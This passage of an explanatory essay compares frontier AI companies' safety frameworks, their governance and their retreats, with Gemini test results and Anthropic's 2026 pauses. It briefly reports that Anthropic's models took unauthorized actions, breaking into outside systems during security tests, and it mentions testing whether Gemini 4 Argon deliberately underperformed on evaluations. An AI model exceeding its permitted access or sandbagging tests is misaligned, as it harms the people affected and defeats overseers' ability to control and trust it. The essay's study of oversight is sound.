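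Later versions weakened this further. In version 3.0, DeepMind called the loss-of-control levels "illustrative only" and attached no rule for accepting or rejecting the risk. Version 3.1 did give the first level real consequences. It became a Tracked Capability Level, a new kind of threshold for harm that is significant but less than severe, and a model that reaches it now gets regular risk assessments, including of high-risk uses inside Google. Version 3.1 also dropped the second level, along with DeepMind's admission that it did not know what to do.

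Google DeepMind also says in version 3.1 that it may wait until a model reaches a capability level to choose specific safeguards, because it cannot always anticipate which ones will be appropriate. Mowshowitz wanted companies to make such choices beforehand.

### Who decides and who finds out

Version 1.0 had no section on governance. In version 2.0, DeepMind named three councils that could approve response plans and assigned one of them, the AGI Safety Council, to periodically review how the company applied the framework. Mowshowitz called this a start and asked for a more formal process. Version 3.1 also has a governance section, but it doesn't name any councils. The GovAI review found this section thin because it doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

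Mowshowitz also praised DeepMind for intending to inform government authorities when a model reached a critical level, even if the company then dealt with the risk. He misread the framework, under which DeepMind aims to share information only if the model poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". If a governance body has accepted the safety case, the company can regard the risk as mitigated, and it has no stated intention to tell anyone. His reading is closer to version 1.0, in which DeepMind was exploring whether to alert outside bodies as soon as a model triggered the early warning tests. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 keep the word "unmitigated".

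### If other companies do not join

Near the start of version 2.0, DeepMind calls frontier AI safety a global public good and says some safeguards lose much of their value unless everyone applies them. It adds that its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

Mowshowitz welcomed the passage as recognising that AI safety is something of a Stag Hunt. In this game, two hunters each choose between chasing a hare alone and hunting a stag, which takes both of them. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, so if both hunt the stag, neither would gain by switching. But a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each will do it only if confident that the other will too. This differs from a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*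 draws the same contrast between building nuclear weapons, which may be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and using them, which is closer to a Stag Hunt.

The comparison fits the theft of weights well. If two companies have equally dangerous models and only one guards its weights, a thief will steal the other's, so the careful company's spending on security hardly makes the public safer. In its announcement of version 2.0, Google DeepMind called this a "collective-action problem" and urged all developers to strengthen security together.

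Another reader of Mowshowitz's review saw the passage as a loophole, and asked whether the Seoul commitments let a company abandon its promises if others did worse, and whether a policy with such a disclaimer fulfilled a commitment at all. The Seoul text contains no such exception, but it lets companies change course if they publicly explain why, so DeepMind would break its promises only if it used the passage without giving a public explanation.

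The reader's argument is stronger, because the clause is much broader than the reasoning behind it. The Stag Hunt may justify waiting for others before adopting level 4 security, but it gives a company no reason to stop testing its own models, since the results are useful whatever its rivals do. DeepMind nevertheless applied the condition to all the protocols in the framework, and did not specify which companies had to join, how similar their protocols had to be, or who would judge. A Stag Hunt also goes well only if the players trust each other to take part, and every company has a reason to hesitate if they all reserve the right to leave when others hesitate.

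Stein-Perlman thought version 2.0 made few firm commitments for the clause to weaken anyway. He liked the material on loss of control but found the framework "not very commitment-y", citing phrases such as "we intend to evaluate" and "we aim to share information". He allowed that the section on safeguards before release might be firmer. It is firmer, because DeepMind states there without qualification that general release happens only after a governance body has approved the safety case, which is the most important promise the clause puts in doubt.

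DeepMind deleted the conditional sentence in version 3.0 and kept the observation that safeguards work best when the whole industry adopts them. A rival's carelessness can still lead DeepMind to weaken the safeguards for a particular model, through the assessment of remaining risk described above, but it is no longer a stated reason to set the whole framework aside.

### The framework applied to Gemini

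DeepMind says it was already applying its framework to Gemini 2.0 when it published version 2.0 of the framework. The first public dispute was over the next generation, Gemini 2.5. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, although it had promised at Seoul to be open about its models' abilities and its risk assessments. A DeepMind spokesperson replied that the model had been tested before release. Both claims could be true without DeepMind having breached the framework, because version 2.0 did not require it to publish its results.

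According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered the alert for cyber uplift, though the company concluded that it had not reached the capability level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alerts for both cyber and CBRN. At first DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CBRN level, but later analysis persuaded the company that it had not.

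DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, published in November 2025, is much more informative. The model reached no critical level. It triggered the cyber alert again, solving 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set but completing none of the 13 in a newer set from start to finish. It scored well below the alert threshold for AI research. It passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth. Outside testers found that the model might save time for people with technical training, but gave untrained people little help with chemical or biological weapons.

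Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the CBRN alert, even though it did better than Deep Think on some biology questions. DeepMind had switched in version 3.0 to assessing the additional harm a model would cause in the real world, which it considers a better measure than ability in isolation. It may well be right, and it kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution. But the newer model, which was more capable in some respects, triggered fewer alerts after DeepMind changed its method, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the difference came from that change. Version 3.1 also allows DeepMind to adjust an alert threshold after a model has triggered it, if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

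Google reported no new alerts for Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* criticised Google for giving only a quick summary of the tests, without details. Google returned to fuller reporting with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026. Riley (2026) reported the same day, in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*, that cybersecurity defenders got access first. Dragan and Popa (2026) discussed the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's CBRN abilities against both the critical and the tracked level, and considers whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed.

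## Whether the companies can be trusted to follow their frameworks

Meta and DeepMind each let their own people judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. A framework's value therefore depends on what it requires, whether the company has procedures for carrying it out, and whether the people in charge want it to work. Mowshowitz argued in his February 2025 review that the value of everything else depends on the company's intentions. He wrote that these frameworks aren't worth much if a company only wants to satisfy the technical requirements. They weren't designed to withstand a company looking for loopholes, and he doubted that anyone could design one that would.

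A company that wanted to release a dangerous model could easily find a loophole. It could point to a rival's model, propose a conveniently narrow deployment, or decide that the uplift was not "significant". Better drafting could close some of these gaps, but the company could still run weak tests and report that the model had passed.

Outsiders cannot see what a company's leaders want, and leaders can change their minds or lose their jobs. In February 2025 Mowshowitz sensed that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was at least trying. That July xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing test results, as researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Grok 4 also exceeded the cyber thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, released in August, omitted those thresholds.

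### Procedures

Even a well-meaning company needs procedures. Suppose a tester finds, three days before a launch, that a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in making a toxin. If the tester reports this only to the manager responsible for the launch date, the finding may not reach anyone else. An escalation procedure specifies who must be told about such a result and how soon. A go/no-go decision is a fixed point at which a named person or committee must approve the release or stop it.

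The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that safety frameworks need this kind of risk governance to serve their purpose, and Mowshowitz found the argument compelling. The Centre compared possible measures by how valuable and how easy they were, and proposed a minimum set. Mowshowitz thought companies should start with the measures that were both valuable and easy, which included escalation procedures and go/no-go decisions, but the minimum set did not seem to him to follow that rule. He also thought the Centre should put more emphasis on culture, because he does not trust any framework without a good culture behind it.

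The industry accepts much of this in principle. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks recommends that companies specify how they will oversee compliance and how they will update the framework, including any special approvals a change needs. But it qualifies most of these recommendations with phrases such as "as appropriate".

### The ranking of February 2025

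Mowshowitz did not explain at length why he put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of DeepMind, and Meta last, but he gave some reasons in his comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised tests at shorter intervals than DeepMind, which had since dropped its fixed intervals. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all said they aimed to act before a model became dangerous, whereas Meta waited for a direct link to a catastrophe.

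Mowshowitz gave Anthropic "a huge edge" on honouring the spirit of its framework, though he offered no evidence for this in the review. He did not give OpenAI the same credit, and in 2024 he had already doubted that it would keep its promise of frequent tests. He expected Meta to honour the spirit of its framework "because the spirit of this one is to not care", but would not have expected it to do the same with a real framework.

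A week later, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, he reviewed three more frameworks. Microsoft's pleasantly surprised him. The company would test models throughout training and account for resources that attackers might acquire later, as he had wanted Meta to do. Its high-risk threshold for autonomy included a model that could do work that would take a generalist several days, which he considered a good definition. But the governance section amounted to "executives are in charge", and he saw no practical barrier to those executives going around the framework.

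He thought Amazon's framework was strong on security but otherwise a stripped-down version of Google's. Amazon treated fully automated AI research as a danger mainly because it might speed up work on weapons and cyberattacks, which he took as a sign of confused thinking. xAI's draft was less complete. He liked that it named the benchmarks it would use and admitted that its plans for loss of control were unfinished, but worried that it relied too much on benchmarks. Even so, he thought all three companies had a better attitude than Meta, which he compared to a child whose mother is forcing it to apologise.

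### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after Mowshowitz ranked it near the top. The new version covers a danger only if it is measurable and meets criteria similar to Meta's four.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, published that May, Mowshowitz objected most strongly to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. He granted that counting only instantaneous or irremediable harms makes some sense, since a harm that people can correct after it starts needs less advance planning. But a sufficiently persuasive model might convince people not to correct the harm. OpenAI had also stopped tracking "unknown unknowns" as a separate category, so he thought it would now deal with a new kind of danger only after somebody had identified it.

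OpenAI also allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but it attached more conditions than DeepMind had. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. Mowshowitz found this reasonable in principle and especially liked the public announcement. He also wanted OpenAI to name the rival, and suggested that a trusted third party compare the two companies' precautions, because otherwise each might claim that the other was the reckless one.

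Mowshowitz had a more basic complaint about governance at OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. Mowshowitz had asked for the preparedness team, the advisory group, the leadership and the board to each have a veto. He called the new version of the framework a "trust us" document and on balance a step backwards, though he appreciated that OpenAI was open about how little it was committing to.

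### Scoring the texts

SaferAI's researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria to test what they commit companies to. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, giving less credit for "we may" than for "we will". One researcher scored the first three areas, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results. The researchers ignored model cards and research papers, so a company got no credit for good work it had not promised in its framework.

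The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice found anywhere among the twelve would have scored 54%.

| Company | Mowshowitz's view, February 2025 | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Among the furthest along, with the best spirit | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | Among the furthest along | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | Close to no policy | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Improving but insufficient | 20% | 12% |
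| Microsoft | Better than expected, weak governance | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | Strong on security, vague elsewhere | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | Incomplete, but trying | 16% | 16% |

SaferAI's scores support Mowshowitz on the top two companies, even though SaferAI assessed the version of OpenAI's framework that he disliked. They don't support him on Meta, which scored a point higher than DeepMind. SaferAI explains that Meta made more explicit commitments to threat modeling and to monitoring models after release, while DeepMind relied more on discretionary language. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. So Meta's framework was better than Mowshowitz allowed, and the company's conduct is stronger evidence for his low opinion of it.

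The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies extreme risks from AI, ranked the frameworks differently from Mowshowitz. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* treated Anthropic's and DeepMind's as stronger than the first version of OpenAI's, which he had preferred to DeepMind's.

The governance results show that few of the procedures existed even on paper. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their go/no-go rules, but DeepMind and Meta scored 10% or less on escalation. Eight companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic did well partly because it had an executive responsible for the policy and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. It also promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the procedures worked.

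SaferAI's ratings have their own limits. The method rewards a company for having a threshold, even one set too high to be useful, and the scorers had to use judgement. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's policy, which came first, has since changed.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It promised to pause if a model reached a new capability level before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise.

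The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Under version 3.0 Anthropic starts from a lower level of protection and will adopt the stronger safeguards only if others do too or if it has a clear lead. RAND's security level 4, for instance, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

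Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one persuaded nobody else to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Williams and Freund add Anthropic's argument that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a serious problem for Mowshowitz's idea of deciding in advance, because a strict rule can distort the judgement that is supposed to trigger it.

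In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals that it grades itself on. It kept its existing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it has met at least one goal early. In October 2026 it completed an automated system, planned for January 2027, for attacking its own biological weapons filters. It judged the system by comparing it with outside hackers who had tried to break the same filters for rewards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, still includes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports.

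In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on 1 April, Mowshowitz concluded that there were now "no commitments, only statements of intent". He held that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he did not think it should pause merely because it had once said it would, and he preferred that it back away from its commitments openly rather than silently. Years earlier, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic for calling the conditions for a pause unclear. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that other employees had said the policy bound the company to a mast. Mowshowitz argued that if the promise depended on what rivals did, Anthropic should have said so prominently from the start, which would also have given rivals more reason to join.

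Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that staff had made the early commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement. But Thomas considered the new policy an improvement and wanted critics to spend more time on whether it would work. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first but came to see it favourably. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred that Anthropic admit this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports.

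Version 3.0 leaves outsiders relying almost entirely on the spirit of the company, which Mowshowitz had thought was Anthropic's strongest point. He still expected Anthropic to do much better than match the least responsible of its major rivals. He was more impressed by the company taking a stand now, such as by refusing to yield to the Department of War, than by any promise to take one later. He also said he would publicly admit he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice.

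### The delay of November 2026

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's framework stated more clearly that the company could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it has since done so. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models broke into outside systems during security tests. OpenAI also paused some of its training.

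On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a larger step. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and began moving more than 100 further employees to safety and security work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, makes clear that the delay is to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, rather than to release, as Nolan's headline suggests. Anthropic had separately held back new models from general release until its filters against misuse improved, and had limited the use of one model inside the company, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

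The delay is the best evidence so far for Mowshowitz's belief in Anthropic's spirit, because Amodei presented it as a choice rather than something a threshold required. It doesn't yet clearly meet his test. Six weeks is short, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the news, although the main harm to the company would be any lead it loses to competitors. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called a general pause infeasible and undesirable.

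Many people who care about safety have lost faith in Anthropic. Nolan reports that several prominent researchers have broken with the company, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe laboratory. Two days after the announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that the standard it wants others to match is "still woefully inadequate".

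### Voluntary promises and the law

After the Paris summit, Mowshowitz listed four conditions for voluntary promises to work. There must be few enough companies to hold responsible, they must be willing to cooperate, outsiders must be able to see what they are doing, and somebody must be ready to step in if they break their word or events get out of hand. He thought only the first was more or less met. Meta had shown that it would not cooperate. President Biden's executive order on AI had been revoked and California's SB 1047 had failed, so the public lacked basic information. He had "less than no faith" that the American government would intervene.

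Legislation has since helped most with the third condition. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must also cover models it uses only internally, and Williams and Freund note that the law requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though SaferAI's researchers say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of the most capable general-purpose models can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk.

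A promise that was voluntary at Seoul can therefore now have legal consequences. But the Californian fine depends on the company's own wording, so a company can lower its legal risk by promising less. Companies can also put their legal duties and their ambitions in separate documents. Anthropic did this with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote two months before it dropped the promise to pause from its better-known policy.

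Outside evaluators may do more to show whether a company means what it says. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei wants the law to require something similar of every frontier developer. He also suggested that Congress let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted, which, if adopted, would partly meet the fourth condition.
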